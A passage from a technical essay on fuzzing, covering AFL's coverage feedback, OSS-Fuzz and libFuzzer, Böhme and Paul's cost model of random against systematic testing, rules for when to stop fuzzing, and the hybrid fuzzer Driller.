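| New blocks | 855 | 1,130 | almost valid RCS diff |
| New edges | 1,452 | 2,070 | context diff with one section |
| New edges or counts (AFL) | 1,765 | 2,597 | context diff with four sections |

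The program, the starting file and the kinds of mutation stay the same, so the experiment isolates the value of the feedback. Long blind fuzzing added 72 blocks to those the starting file reached. Keeping inputs that reached a new block added 699, nearly ten times as many, for about the same number of tests. A fuzzer that kept inputs with new edges reached 70% more blocks than one that kept only inputs with new blocks, presumably because an input that only runs known blocks in a new order can be a step towards new ones. Tracking hit counts added a further 313 blocks.

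In a second experiment, Zalewski removed the random stages and, since the remaining ones could not change a file's length, started from a valid diff. Blind fuzzing reached 1,101 blocks, fuzzing guided by block coverage 1,255, by edge coverage 1,259 and by the full AFL rule 1,452. Zalewski describes the results as roughly similar to the first experiment's, but blind fuzzing reached 76% of AFL's total, up from 13%, and the advantage of edges over blocks almost vanished. A good seed probably provides much of the coverage that would otherwise require feedback, though the change in mutations may also explain part of the difference.

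The author tested his own tool on one program. He gives a single figure for each rule, without repeated sessions to show how much chance affects it. The results also concern coverage far more than bugs, since the full AFL rule found only one crash in the second experiment and the other rules found none. The gap of 228 to 855 blocks is too large to dismiss as luck, but the value of the hit counts is less certain. The general direction agrees with other experience. *Beyond Sanitizers* (Serebryany and Collingbourne, 2015) rated coverage-guided fuzzing as 10 to 1,000 times faster than plain mutation.

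For years, researchers and practitioners often built on AFL by copying the whole project unchanged, and many of its internal choices remained untested. Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues noted this in *Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop* and used FuzzBench to examine those choices separately.

### Zalewski's case against symbolic execution

By early 2015 AFL was well known, and in his post *Symbolic execution in vuln research* Zalewski asked why symbolic execution was not. He granted that the method had remarkable potential and that fuzzing was extremely crude by comparison. But he was "fairly certain that probably around 70%" of the remote-code-execution vulnerabilities of the previous few years had been found with fairly simple fuzzers. Such vulnerabilities let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. He attributed almost all of the remaining 30% to manual work, and wrote that there was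 very little trace of symbolic execution in public bug trackers and security advisories.

Some people blamed this on stubborn or ignorant practitioners. Zalewski replied that they are quick to adopt tools that serve them well, and offered three other explanations:

- **Unreleased code.** The developers of SAGE and of Mayhem, a tool from Carnegie Mellon University, had not published their code, so outsiders could not check or extend the results.
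- **Understated limits.** Mayhem had found thousands of bugs, but most seemed trivial and affected obscure programs that did not matter for security. Zalewski suspected that it struggled with more important software, and that the published work did not say so plainly.
- **Retrospective comparisons.** After the discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that exposed the memory of web servers, several teams claimed that their tools would have found it. People who already know where a bug is tend to set up the tool to suit it.

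He asked researchers to release their tools and use them to find new and interesting bugs in software that practitioners care about.

### Testing the argument

The 70% figure is Zalewski's impression. He published no list of vulnerabilities and no rule for assigning each one to a method. Others have repeated the figure, including Stuntz (2017), who put it on a slide for programmers in *High Speed Bug Discovery with Fuzzing*. AFL's introduction, as reproduced in Google's *Challenges of guided fuzzing*, credits fuzzing with the "vast majority" of such bugs, but Zalewski also wrote AFL's documentation, so this isn't independent confirmation.

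Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence about AFL. Hardly anyone had used AFL before September 2014, so most of the bugs must have come from older fuzzers. Many of those fuzzers were not especially simple. In April 2015, Zalewski wrote in the mailing-list thread *Hanno Boeck found Heartbleed using afl + ASan!* that fuzzers built for a particular protocol probably accounted for a significant majority of serious bugs. Such fuzzers take a long time to build and depend on their authors' knowledge of the protocol. The count also depends on how many people use each method. If a hundred people run fuzzers and two run symbolic execution, fuzzing will account for most of the recorded bugs even if both methods find the same number per hour of work.

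Zalewski later listed high-impact vulnerabilities in widely used software and sent an anonymous survey to the people who had reported them. About 80% had replied when he released the first results, according to SecurityWeek's *Many High-Impact Flaws Discovered Using Fuzzers*. Respondents commonly used fuzzers, most often AFL, and many used memory checkers such as AddressSanitizer. They had not relied on concolic tools or static analysis frameworks. This reasonably supports the claim that symbolic execution played almost no part in public bug hunting. The early results gave no percentage for fuzzing, so they can't confirm or refute the 70% figure.

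The survey also started from public records, which is the main weakness of the argument. Microsoft ran SAGE on its own products before release, and bugs fixed at that stage normally get no advisory or entry in a public database. SAGE could therefore have been very successful and still have left as little public evidence as Zalewski described. When he presented the survey, he acknowledged that internal teams find flaws that never become public, and that comparisons with their work involve some speculation. Public records also miss bugs that companies found by fuzzing before release, so we can't tell which method the records understate more.

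Secrecy explains less than Zalewski suggested. It made SAGE's results hard to check, but KLEE was freely available and still served mainly as a base for research. Publishing code doesn't guarantee that practitioners will use it. *A Systematic Review of Integration and Reproducibility of Fuzzing Research into AFL++* (2026) surveyed 405 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2024 and identified 60 that extended AFL or AFL++. AFL++ had adopted few of their ideas, mainly because of irreproducible results, complex external dependencies and limited practical benefit. Zalewski had made similar complaints about symbolic execution. The review also measured AFL++'s progress over the years, using 645,000 CPU-hours of experiments, and found that coverage gains had largely stalled.

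Zalewski's warning about retrospective comparisons also applies to AFL, as he said himself. In April 2015 Hanno Böck found Heartbleed again with AFL and AddressSanitizer after only six hours of running. Wheeler (2015) called this big news in *Heartbleed found with american fuzzy lop (afl) and Address Sanitizer (ASan)*. AFL could test only programs that read files, so Böck had written a small harness to feed file contents to OpenSSL's network code. Zalewski asked whether anybody would have set up AFL this way, on this code, before knowing about the bug, and if so, why nobody had.

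In the same thread, Wheeler defended the experiment, arguing that such a harness works for many protocols. By contrast, one maker of static analysis tools had responded to Heartbleed with a new rule that caught that bug and a few very similar ones. Wheeler also disputed that toolmakers had claimed they would have found Heartbleed. The reputable ones he had read, all makers of static analysis tools, admitted that their products had missed it.

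A researcher at Google and the security company Codenomicon both discovered Heartbleed. The researcher found it by reading the source code, and Codenomicon found it with a fuzzer that its engineers had programmed with a description of the protocol. They had also given the fuzzer an oracle that checked the server's responses, which was essential because reading beyond the end of a buffer does not normally crash a program.

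## libFuzzer and OSS-Fuzz: fuzzing as a permanent service

Zalewski had asked why nobody set up a fuzzer on OpenSSL's network code before Heartbleed. Google responded to the same bug by starting OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes important open-source projects, as Serebryany explained in a 2017 talk, *OSS-Fuzz*. Two Google engineers quoted in Vumetric's *Google urges open source community to fuzz test code* (2022) said that fuzzing was uncommon at the time of Heartbleed and took developers a lot of manual work. A service for hundreds of projects needed a fuzzer that developers could set up with a few lines of code.

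### One function in a loop

OSS-Fuzz began with libFuzzer, a coverage-guided fuzzer that comes with LLVM's C compiler. While AFL normally tests a whole program, libFuzzer tests a single function. The tester writes a harness with a fixed name that receives a block of bytes and its length, as LLVM's *libFuzzer* documentation explains. For the `check` function, it could look like this:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
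    unsigned int x;
    if (size < sizeof x) return 0;
    memcpy(&x, data, sizeof x);
    check(x);
    return 0;
}
```

The compiler option `-fsanitize=fuzzer,address` adds coverage recording, the fuzzer and AddressSanitizer. The resulting program repeatedly generates an input, calls the harness with it, and keeps the input if it reached new coverage, all within one process.

Calling the target in a loop inside one process saves the time needed to create a process for every test. If creating a process takes a millisecond and a small parser needs 20 microseconds for a typical input, a fuzzer that creates a process each time completes about 980 tests a second, while one that calls the parser in a loop completes up to 50,000. If the parser needs 20 milliseconds, the rates are 48 and 50, so the design mainly helps with small, fast functions. HelpMeTest's *libFuzzer Guide* likewise claims a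 gain of orders of magnitude over AFL only for code that parses quickly. AFL's fork server already avoids part of the overhead of creating processes.

The disadvantage is that all runs share the same memory. If the function changes a global variable, a later run may behave differently, and a crash may not recur when a developer runs that input alone. LLVM therefore asks for harnesses that are as deterministic as possible. They must also accept any input, including an empty one, and never exit the process. When a run crashes, libFuzzer saves the input to a file and stops. By default, it also reports a failure if a run takes more than 20 minutes or the process uses more than two gigabytes of memory.

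Checksums are a common obstacle for fuzzers. A PNG file contains one for every section, so a decoder rejects almost any mutated file. LLVM recommends that developers remove these hard-to-pass checks by hand in a special build for fuzzing.

For other hard branches, libFuzzer has an optional value profile mode. Whenever the program compares two numbers, this mode counts the bits in which they differ and treats each new count at that comparison as new coverage. The comparison with 0xdeadbeef in `check` then has 33 possible results, from 32 wrong bits down to none, so the fuzzer can correct the number gradually. Starting from a value with 16 wrong bits, it would need about 108 random single-bit flips on average if it always worked from the closest value so far, compared with 4.3 billion attempts for blind guessing. However, the mode can halve the fuzzer's speed and make the corpus several times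 larger.

The original developers of libFuzzer have moved to another fuzzer, Centipede, and the LLVM project now promises little more than bug fixes for libFuzzer. Existing harnesses remain useful because they don't depend on libFuzzer. OSS-Fuzz also runs them with the fuzzers AFL++ and Honggfuzz.

### From harness to bug report

Google runs the fuzzers with a system called ClusterFuzz, which also automates most of the work that follows a crash. Google's *Architecture* page and the *ClusterFuzz* documentation describe these steps:

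1. A maintainer or volunteer writes one or more harnesses and a build configuration. Google accepts projects that have many users or that critical infrastructure depends on.
2. OSS-Fuzz builds the harnesses with sanitizers, and ClusterFuzz runs them.
3. When an input causes a crash, ClusterFuzz checks whether the crash is a duplicate of one it already knows. It shortens the input and looks for the code change that introduced the bug by repeatedly halving the range of possible versions. For 1,000 versions, this takes about ten tests.
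4. ClusterFuzz files a report and notifies the project's owners.
5. After the developers change the code, ClusterFuzz verifies the fix and closes the report. Google publishes the report at that point, or 90 days after filing it if that comes sooner.

One of the first users of OSS-Fuzz was FreeType, a library that displays text on over a billion devices. Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016) recounts that a developer changed FreeType's source code, and within a few hours the fuzzer found that the library now read past the end of a buffer. OSS-Fuzz notified the maintainer, the maintainer fixed the bug, and OSS-Fuzz confirmed the fix, all in one day.

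Until recently, maintainers had to write the fixes themselves. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced that Google would attach patches from CodeMender, an AI agent, to reports of memory errors in C and C++ projects. During the trial phase, Google engineers review each patch first.

### Bugs, projects and machines

After OSS-Fuzz had run for five months, Google (2017) counted over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, including 264 potential security vulnerabilities. Google (2023) reported that the service had helped people fix over 8,800 vulnerabilities and 28,000 bugs in 850 projects. The latest official totals, published on Google's *OSS-Fuzz* project page and dated May 2025, are over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. In July 2026, Kilian and Ingram gave only a rough figure of "tens of thousands of bugs".

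These are Google's own counts, and outsiders can look up only some of the vulnerabilities in public databases. In August 2026, the Open Source Vulnerabilities (OSV) database listed 3,982 entries from OSS-Fuzz, less than a third of Google's total.

The figures for computing power are less consistent. Black Hat's *ClusterFuzz* (2019), a conference talk summary, gives over 25,000 processor cores and 2,500 harnesses. One undated version of the documentation gives 100,000 virtual machines for OSS-Fuzz, and another version of *ClusterFuzz* gives 30,000 for Google's installation.

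Google reported that OSS-Fuzz ran about four trillion test inputs a week at launch and ten trillion a day five months later. Over those five months, the number of bugs found rose by about 850, or five to six a day. At ten trillion inputs a day, that would be nearly two trillion inputs per bug. The real average must have been lower, because the service was still growing, but it was probably in the hundreds of billions.

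### Which advantages belong to fuzzing?

A symbolic executor could not have matched this speed. SAGE needed 1.2 seconds per new test in its Office run, and at that rate ten trillion tests would take about 380,000 machine-years. This comparison overstates fuzzing's advantage, because SAGE was analysing a large application and aimed each test at a new path, whereas nearly all of a fuzzer's inputs repeat behaviour it has already recorded.

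Sanitizers are no advantage over symbolic execution, since SAGE and KLEE also checked for memory errors.

Both methods also produce inputs that developers can run. This matters to a service that files thousands of reports, because maintainers soon ignore a tool that wastes their time. Kilian and Ingram claim a "near-zero false positive rate" for OSS-Fuzz and contrast it with AI agents that scan code and often report bugs that don't exist. The claim fits sanitizer crashes better than timeouts, which are often false alarms, according to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*. A harness can also call a library in a way that no real application does, so even a genuine crash may not matter. A symbolic execution tool would have the same problem with the same harness.

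A developer using libFuzzer needs little beyond a harness and a compiler option. Symbolic execution could have shared part of this easy setup, since a symbolic executor could use the same harnesses by treating the input bytes as unknowns. Many of these harnesses test code that only reads from memory, so the executor would need few of the operating-system models that KLEE's developers had to write. But path explosion and slow solver queries would remain, as would the manual tuning that SAGE needed for each new program.

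Testing every new version of the code doesn't require a fuzzer. Google reported that OSS-Fuzz often caught bugs just hours after a developer introduced them, while the change was still fresh in the developer's mind. A symbolic executor could also save its tests and quickly rerun them on each version, although it would take longer to analyse new code. Google also paid for the machines and staff, which it could have done for another method.

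The totals are therefore strong evidence that the service as a whole works, but much weaker evidence that mutation is better than constraint solving. Speed is the only advantage that clearly belongs to fuzzing, and nobody has measured how many of the 50,000 bugs depended on that speed.

### No comparable service for symbolic execution

Symbolic execution has never had a free public service of this size. If each of SAGE's machines had eight cores, the 25,000 cores that Google reported in 2019 would provide SAGE's 500 machine-years in about two months. Microsoft announced a fuzzing service, Project Springfield, two months before OSS-Fuzz, but it was proprietary and customers had to pay for it (Townsend, 2016, *Google Launches OSS-Fuzz Open Source Fuzzing Service*).

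We don't know how many bugs a solver would have found with OSS-Fuzz's machines, harnesses and years of maintenance. It would probably have found some that the fuzzers missed, since the hybrid fuzzer QSYM found new bugs in programs that OSS-Fuzz had already tested.

The totals also consist mainly of bugs that a crash or a sanitizer can reveal. NOVA, an AI system from the security company Palo Alto Networks, read the source code of 3,915 open-source projects and reported 14,090 vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026), only 1,121 of them, or 8%, were of kinds that fuzzers handle well. Most of the others leave the program running normally. For example, a website may check who a user is but not what that user may do. The company has not named the affected projects, so outsiders cannot check the count. The share also varies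 by language, and memory errors were much more common among the C and C++ projects. Still, a fuzzer that detects only crashes would miss a broken permission check however many inputs it tried, and so would a symbolic executor that looked only for memory errors.

### Seven years of fuzzing GStreamer

Serious memory errors can also survive in projects that OSS-Fuzz has tested for years. In December 2024, Antonio Morales of GitHub Security Lab discovered 29 new vulnerabilities, several of them high-risk, in GStreamer, the multimedia framework of the widely used Linux desktop GNOME. OSS-Fuzz had been continuously fuzzing GStreamer for seven years. On Ubuntu, GStreamer processes media files when a user plays them and even when the file manager creates thumbnails for a folder, so an attacker may only need to get a file onto the disk.

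Morales found a simple explanation in OSS-Fuzz's public statistics, which showed that GStreamer had only two active harnesses, together covering about 19% of its code. By contrast, OpenSSL had 139 harnesses, and the tests of the compression library bzip2 covered 93% of its code. More machine time would not have found bugs in code that GStreamer's harnesses could not reach. Morales also blames a false sense of security among developers, who may enrol a project and then forget about it. Some enrolled projects fail to build, so OSS-Fuzz isn't testing them.

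A project can have respectable coverage and still depend on code that nobody fuzzes. Poppler, the PDF library in Ubuntu's document viewers, had 16 harnesses and about 60% coverage. The same viewers also load DjVuLibre, a library for reading an older scanned-document format, which OSS-Fuzz's build did not include. Morales found a critical vulnerability in DjVuLibre, and a colleague used it to build an attack that takes over the computer when the victim opens a file.

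Google has since used language models to write additional harnesses, which it credited with finding 26 new vulnerabilities (Google, 2024). One was an out-of-bounds write in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. Google said the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it (The Hacker News, 2024). The fuzzers were the same kind as before, so the missing harnesses were probably the main obstacle to finding these bugs.

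### When coverage stops rising

Reaching the code that contains a bug is often not enough to trigger it. Borgolte (2026) argued in *Who the Fuzz Cares About Code Coverage?* that modern fuzzers typically stop gaining coverage after about 48 hours. They discard an input that runs already covered code on new data, even if that data puts the program in a state from which it could reach a bug.

StorFuzz, a tool from Borgolte's group, also records a simplified form of the values that a program writes to memory, and keeps inputs that produce new ones. It found 50 new bugs in seven OSS-Fuzz projects, including one in the media player VLC that had been there since 2011. In another case, OSS-Fuzz had executed the faulty code but never in the state that triggers the bug. Borgolte was presenting his own group's work, but the VLC bug is hard to dismiss, because OSS-Fuzz had been testing that program for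 more than four years without finding it.

Morales gives an example from a web server. To calculate a size, the server divides by 4,312 − p, where p is the amount of padding the client requests, so it crashes only if p is 4,312. The fuzzer ran this line 1,910 times without an error, and the line counted as covered after the first run. A mode that tracks only comparisons doesn't help because the line contains none, although libFuzzer can also record the values used in divisions. KLEE's check for zero divisors would find the value with one trivial query.

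Other bugs need inputs or running times far beyond the usual limits. One in the XML library libxml2 requires a file of more than two gigabytes, while AFL normally limits inputs to one megabyte. A bug in Poppler appears only after a 32-bit counter has gone through all 4.3 billion values, and demonstrating it took 12 hours. Morales suggests static analysis, concolic execution or manual review for such cases. Concolic execution would probably not work well either, because a run that long produces an enormous path constraint unless the engine can summarize the loop. People still find some of these bugs by reading the code, and so do language models. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, found that a model-based system and a fuzzer reported largely different vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

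## When cheap random tests beat costly targeted ones: the probability model

Speed was the one advantage in OSS-Fuzz's record that clearly belonged to fuzzing. Whether it outweighs a solver's precision depends on how much longer a targeted test takes and how rare the bug-triggering inputs are. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2014) models this trade-off probabilistically. The 2015 journal version, *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, adds simulations and a strategy that combines random and targeted testing.

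The model divides a program's possible inputs into classes. Either all inputs in a class trigger the same error or none of them triggers any, so a single test settles the whole class. The tester doesn't know in advance which classes contain errors, and can use one of two methods:

- **Random testing** draws each input uniformly from all possible inputs. A test costs one unit of time and may land in a class that an earlier test has already covered.
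- **Systematic testing** picks an untested class at random and runs one input from it. It never repeats a class, but each test costs c units, including the time to analyse the program.

Progress is the share x of all possible inputs that lie in tested classes. If x is 0.9 and no test has failed, the program handles at least 90% of its inputs correctly.

Symbolic execution resembles the systematic method if each path counts as a class, but one path can contain both harmless and failing inputs, as in the function above that writes to position `x` of an array. Real tools also test some classes twice and miss others. The model therefore compares random testing with an idealized systematic method.

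### The break-even cost for equal classes

Suppose that there are k classes of equal size. One random test misses a given class with probability 1 − 1/k. All of n tests miss it with probability (1 − 1/k)^n, which is close to e^(−n/k) when k is large. The expected share covered is then 1 − e^(−n/k). Setting this equal to x and solving for n gives the number of random tests:

n = k · ln(1/(1 − x))

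Systematic testing needs x·k tests, which take c·x·k units of time. The two methods take equally long when

c = ln(1/(1 − x)) / x

For 90% coverage, systematic and random testing break even when a systematic test takes about 2.6 times as long as a random one, whether the program has a thousand classes or a billion. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test must take less than 26 milliseconds to reach that coverage sooner.

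| Share of inputs covered | Random tests, 1,000 equal classes | Systematic tests | Break-even c, equal classes | Upper bound on c, any class sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,609 | 800 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 2,303 | 900 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 99% | 4,605 | 990 | 4.7 | 37 |
| 99.9% | 6,908 | 999 | 6.9 | 368 |

Random testing starts well because almost every early test lands in a new class, but at 90% coverage only one test in ten does. Böhme and Paul illustrate this with 100 classes and c = 2. After 80 units of time, random testing has covered 55% of the inputs and systematic testing 40%. After 160 units, both have reached 80%, and systematic testing is ahead from then on.

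Even the goal of complete coverage doesn't justify a very slow analysis if all classes are equally likely to be hit. Random testing needs about 7,500 tests on average to reach all of 1,000 classes, and 14.4 million to reach all of a million. Targeted testing therefore breaks even when each test takes 7.5 times as long as a random one in the smaller case, and only 14.4 times as long in the larger.

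The last column of the table shows Böhme and Paul's general result. For any program, any class sizes and any share x of at least 63%, random testing is expected to reach x sooner if c exceeds 1/(e·x·(1 − x)). The break-even value of c comes close to this bound when the input space has one very large class and many small ones. For x = 0.9, the large class would hold about 73% of all inputs, and the small classes would divide the rest equally. In less extreme cases, the break-even value is far below the bound. In Böhme and Paul's simulations, it never exceeded 7 for 99% coverage.

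The bound depends only on x, so if analysis time grows with program size while the time for a random test doesn't, random testing reaches the same share sooner once a program is large enough. Generational search in SAGE raises that size threshold by using one analysis to generate many tests. The value of c also depends heavily on how engineers build the solver side, as later hybrid tools showed.

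### One class in 4.3 billion

The result reverses when a bug lies in a very small class. The `check` function has three classes: `x` equal to zero, `x` equal to 0xdeadbeef, and all other values. The first random test almost certainly falls in the third class, which covers 99.99999995% of the inputs. Random testing therefore wins easily by the measure above, even though this test misses the only bug.

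Finding that bug takes 2^32 random tests on average. Systematic testing takes an average of two, because the faulty class is equally likely to come first, second or third. The two methods therefore break even when a systematic test takes about 2.1 billion times as long as a random one. At 1,000 random tests a second, the solver could take almost 25 days for each input and still find the bug as quickly.

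For security, whether a bug exists usually matters more than the share of inputs that trigger it. An attacker chooses the input, so a failure on one value in 4.3 billion can be as dangerous as a failure on half of them.

Most programs contain both kinds of class. For example, a program might have 1,000 classes of nearly equal size and another that contains only one input out of 2^32. If a random test takes a millisecond and a systematic test takes a second, c is 1,000. A simple hybrid could run random tests until 10,000 in a row find nothing new, then call the solver.

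| Method | All 1,000 common classes | All 1,001 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Random only | 7.5 seconds | 50 days |
| Systematic only | 17 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Random, then systematic | 7.5 seconds | 19 seconds |

The hybrid wins by such a large margin because the solver has to produce only one input. The hybrid spends 10 seconds on fruitless testing because it cannot detect when the common classes have run out.

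### When to switch

Böhme and Paul derive a more general rule, which is to test randomly until the expected time to the next discovery exceeds c and then switch to systematic testing. With k equal classes, the switch comes after k·(1 − 1/c) of them have been found. If k is 1,000 and c is 10, the tester switches after 900 classes, when each discovery takes ten random tests on average. The random phase takes about 2,300 units and the remaining 100 classes take 1,000. The total is about 3,300 units, compared with about 7,500 for random testing alone and 10,000 for systematic testing alone.

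Their algorithm predicts the next discovery by fitting an exponential curve to the times of earlier discoveries. They prove that the hybrid is at least as fast on average as either method alone, assuming that c is known and constant and that switching takes no time.

They also simulated 1,000 classes, 20 of which contained errors, under four distributions of class size. The hybrid performed about as well as the better method or beat both. In the most uneven distribution, random testing found fewer than three of the 20 errors in 10,000 tests. If each systematic test took 100 times as long as a random one, systematic testing would find two errors on average in the same time, about as many as random testing.

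The distribution matters even more when testing time is fixed. In Böhme and Paul's example, a program has a million paths, and a random test has a 1 in 100 million chance of following the rarest. Each random test takes 10 milliseconds, and the tester has one hour. They conclude that symbolic execution is worth choosing only if it takes less than about a second per test. But this limit assumes that random testing finds every path as slowly as the rarest one. If all paths were equally likely, random testing would cover about 302,000 of them in the hour, and symbolic execution would have to take less than 12 milliseconds per path to keep up. Taking less than a second per test is therefore necessary but may be far from sufficient.

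In the model, the tester can switch only once, from random tests to targeted ones. In a real program, an input that passes a hard branch may give access to a lot of code that mutation can explore quickly, so it may help to return to random tests afterwards.

### Why each further bug costs more

Anyone who runs a service like OSS-Fuzz also has to decide whether to buy more machines. In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran libFuzzer and AFL on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Each doubling of the number of test inputs added roughly the same number of new discoveries, for crashes, known vulnerabilities and several measures of coverage. To find one new bug every week in an unchanged program, a tester may therefore have to double the number of machines every week.

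Suppose a program has one bug that a random test triggers with probability 1/2, another with probability 1/4, another with 1/8, and so on. A bug with probability p typically takes about 1/p tests to find. A million tests will then find about 20 bugs and a billion will find about 30, so the last ten bugs take about a thousand times as many tests as the first 20.

The pattern depends on the bugs' rarity varying over many orders of magnitude. If only one bug remains, or if all remaining bugs are equally rare, doubling a small number of tests roughly doubles the chance of finding one. Böhme and Falk infer from their data that the rarity of real discoveries varies widely enough. For 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, a straight line on a logarithmic scale explained more than 98% of the variation. AFL did worse on three of six other programs, where even repeated doubling did not bring a steady gain in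 new corpus inputs.

Böhme and Falk simulated hundreds of parallel machines by recording ordinary fuzzing sessions and dividing the time stamps by the number of machines. A discovery after six hours counts as one after 45 minutes on eight machines. This assumes the machines share every useful input instantly, which makes the results optimistic. In a preliminary experiment with real parallel fuzzers, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers without a shared corpus scaled little better than 32 black-box fuzzers.

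As their second result, Böhme and Falk report that 512 machines would cut the time to find the same known vulnerabilities from 5 hours and 40 minutes to under a minute. Their simulation divides every time stamp by 512, so it had to produce such a reduction, and the result isn't separate evidence. The finding about new bugs doesn't have this problem, because it depends on when the discoveries occurred. However, most of the sessions lasted only six hours, and Böhme and Falk removed the seed files from the OSS-Fuzz programs to leave more for the fuzzer to discover.

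They use the result to compare a defender with an attacker. Suppose Google finds nothing more with 25,000 machines, then finds five critical bugs in a month with 100 times as many, and fixes them. An attacker with 100 times as many machines again would find at most about five more. They put the chance that an attacker with only twice as many machines as Google finds another at about 15%, which seems too low. If multiplying the machines by 100 yields five bugs, doubling them yields 5 × log 2 / log 100, or 0.75 bugs on average.

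The exponential growth in effort applies to a single fuzzer that nobody improves. Security practitioners who commented on the work pointed out that better mutations or feedback can reduce the effort needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude. A solver does the same for the bug in `check`.

### What a run without failures shows

Because each discovery takes more testing than the last, every tester eventually stops without knowing whether bugs remain. People asked how much testing is enough long before modern fuzzers existed. In *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, Hamlet (1985) proposed a theory that gives the number of tests needed to guarantee correctness with a given probability.

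A simpler calculation gives an upper bound on the failure rate. Let p be the unknown probability that a random test fails. If the tests are independent, n of them all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean tests, the upper bound at 95% confidence is 0.3%, and after a million it is three in a million. Bringing the bound below one in a billion takes three billion clean tests, or about 35 days at 1,000 a second. The 95% means that if p were above the bound, a clean run this long would have less than a 5% chance of happening. It does not mean that the program is 95% likely to be correct.

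The same arithmetic gives the earlier figure for `check`, where a fuzzer has a 5% chance of missing the bug after 150 days. It applies to any independent trials, including responses sampled from a language model. The bound covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, so it does not cover inputs chosen by an attacker who is searching for a failure.

The rule of three uses nothing except the absence of failures. The Good–Turing estimate also uses what the tests did. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces it through Alan Turing's work on the Enigma cipher machine, and I. J. Good published it in 1953 as a way to estimate how many animals belong to species that nobody has yet observed. For software, the species can be execution paths. As Barakat, in *Towards the absence of bugs*, sets out, the probability that the next test belongs to a new species is approximately

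n₁ / N

where N is the number of tests and n₁ the number of species that occurred exactly once.

To see why, suppose each test has probability p of hitting a given species. The species occurs exactly once in N tests with probability N·p·(1 − p)^(N−1). Dividing by N gives p·(1 − p)^(N−1), the probability that the first N − 1 tests miss the species and the Nth hits it. Summing over all species gives the probability that the Nth test finds a new one.

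In the example with 1,000 equal classes, about 230 classes have occurred exactly once after 2,303 random tests. The estimate is therefore 230/2,303, or 10%, which matches the actual share of inputs not yet covered. The tester can calculate it without knowing how many classes there are. A hybrid could use it to decide when to call the solver, since N/n₁ estimates how many random tests the next discovery will take.

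Lee and Böhme, in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, distinguish this discovery probability from residual risk, the probability that the next test finds a new bug. A first failure would be something new, so the discovery probability is an upper bound on the risk. Suppose a million random tests have all passed, and 40 paths occurred only once. The estimated discovery probability is 40 in a million. For the failure rate alone, the rule of three gives a tighter limit of three in a million, but the larger figure is evidence that a good deal of behaviour remains unexplored.

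The estimate can also be far too reassuring. A million random tests of `check` will almost certainly all follow the same path. Since no path occurs exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, even though two of the three paths remain unseen and one of them contains the bug. The rule of three, by contrast, gives an upper bound of three in a million on the failure rate, well above the true rate of one in 4.3 billion.

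### Why feedback biases the estimates

Both calculations assume that every test comes from the same distribution and doesn't depend on earlier results. A coverage-guided fuzzer violates this assumption by design, because each input it keeps can raise the probability that later tests trigger a particular bug.

Suppose one mutation in a million passes a certain check, and behind the check one mutation in 256 crashes the program. At the start, a test has about a 1 in 256 million chance of causing a crash. After a million tests without a crash, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three in a million on the crash rate. Then the fuzzer passes the check and keeps that input to mutate further. As long as the new mutations leave the bytes for the check intact, about one in 256 causes a crash, which is 1,300 times the upper bound.

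Feedback also distorts n₁, the count of species that occurred once. When a test reaches a new path, the fuzzer mutates that input, and its descendants may soon follow the same path thousands of times. The path then no longer counts towards n₁, so the estimate falls, even though the fuzzer may now be closer to unexplored code. Liyanage (2021) notes that black-box and white-box fuzzing already had approaches to this kind of quantitative reasoning, and distinguishes grey-box fuzzing by its use of program feedback.

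A tester can restore independence by freezing the corpus and drawing a fresh batch of random mutations from it. The rule of three then holds for that batch, but its bound applies only to the frozen fuzzer. Adding another input to the corpus would change the probabilities again.

Many testers could instead stop when discoveries become too infrequent. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, give the example of stopping when the fuzzer finds fewer than ten new branches per 15 minutes, and investigate how well testers can predict that rate. Such a threshold helps testers decide whether more machine time is worthwhile, but it doesn't estimate the chance that a bug remains. It also doesn't account for code the fuzzer can't reach, which was most of the code in GStreamer's case. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, therefore use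 the amount of reachable code to measure a fuzzer's effectiveness.

Even in code that a fuzzer can reach, a period of slow progress can end abruptly. When Böhme and Falk ran AFL on the XML library libxml2, coverage followed one trend and then suddenly increased. They extended the sessions to three months, and coverage settled into a second trend that nobody could have predicted from the first.

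## Driller and the DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge: calling the solver when the fuzzer is stuck

Coverage can jump like this when a fuzzer finally passes a hard branch with a lot of code behind it. Driller, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, uses a solver to get past such branches sooner. It is a hybrid fuzzer, meaning a coverage-guided fuzzer that uses concolic execution on hard branches.

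Driller's developers built it for the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Competing systems had to find, exploit and repair bugs without human help. Salls (2020), a member of the team, recalled in the thesis *Fuzzing and Symbolic Execution to Identify and Patch Bugs* that they first tried popular fuzzers on the contest's programs and found that checksums, string comparisons and fixed values held the fuzzers up.

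### Compartments

*Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues) distinguishes general input, such as a user's name, which has many valid values, from specific input, such as a command the program must recognize, which has very few. The checks on specific input divide a program into compartments.

A server might read the name of a command and then its parameters. Random mutation is very unlikely to produce a valid name, but a solver can derive one from the comparison in the code. The code that then processes the parameters may contain loops that a fuzzer can explore quickly but that cause path explosion in a symbolic executor. Driller therefore uses the fuzzer to explore within each compartment and the solver to get from one compartment to the next.

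### The cycle

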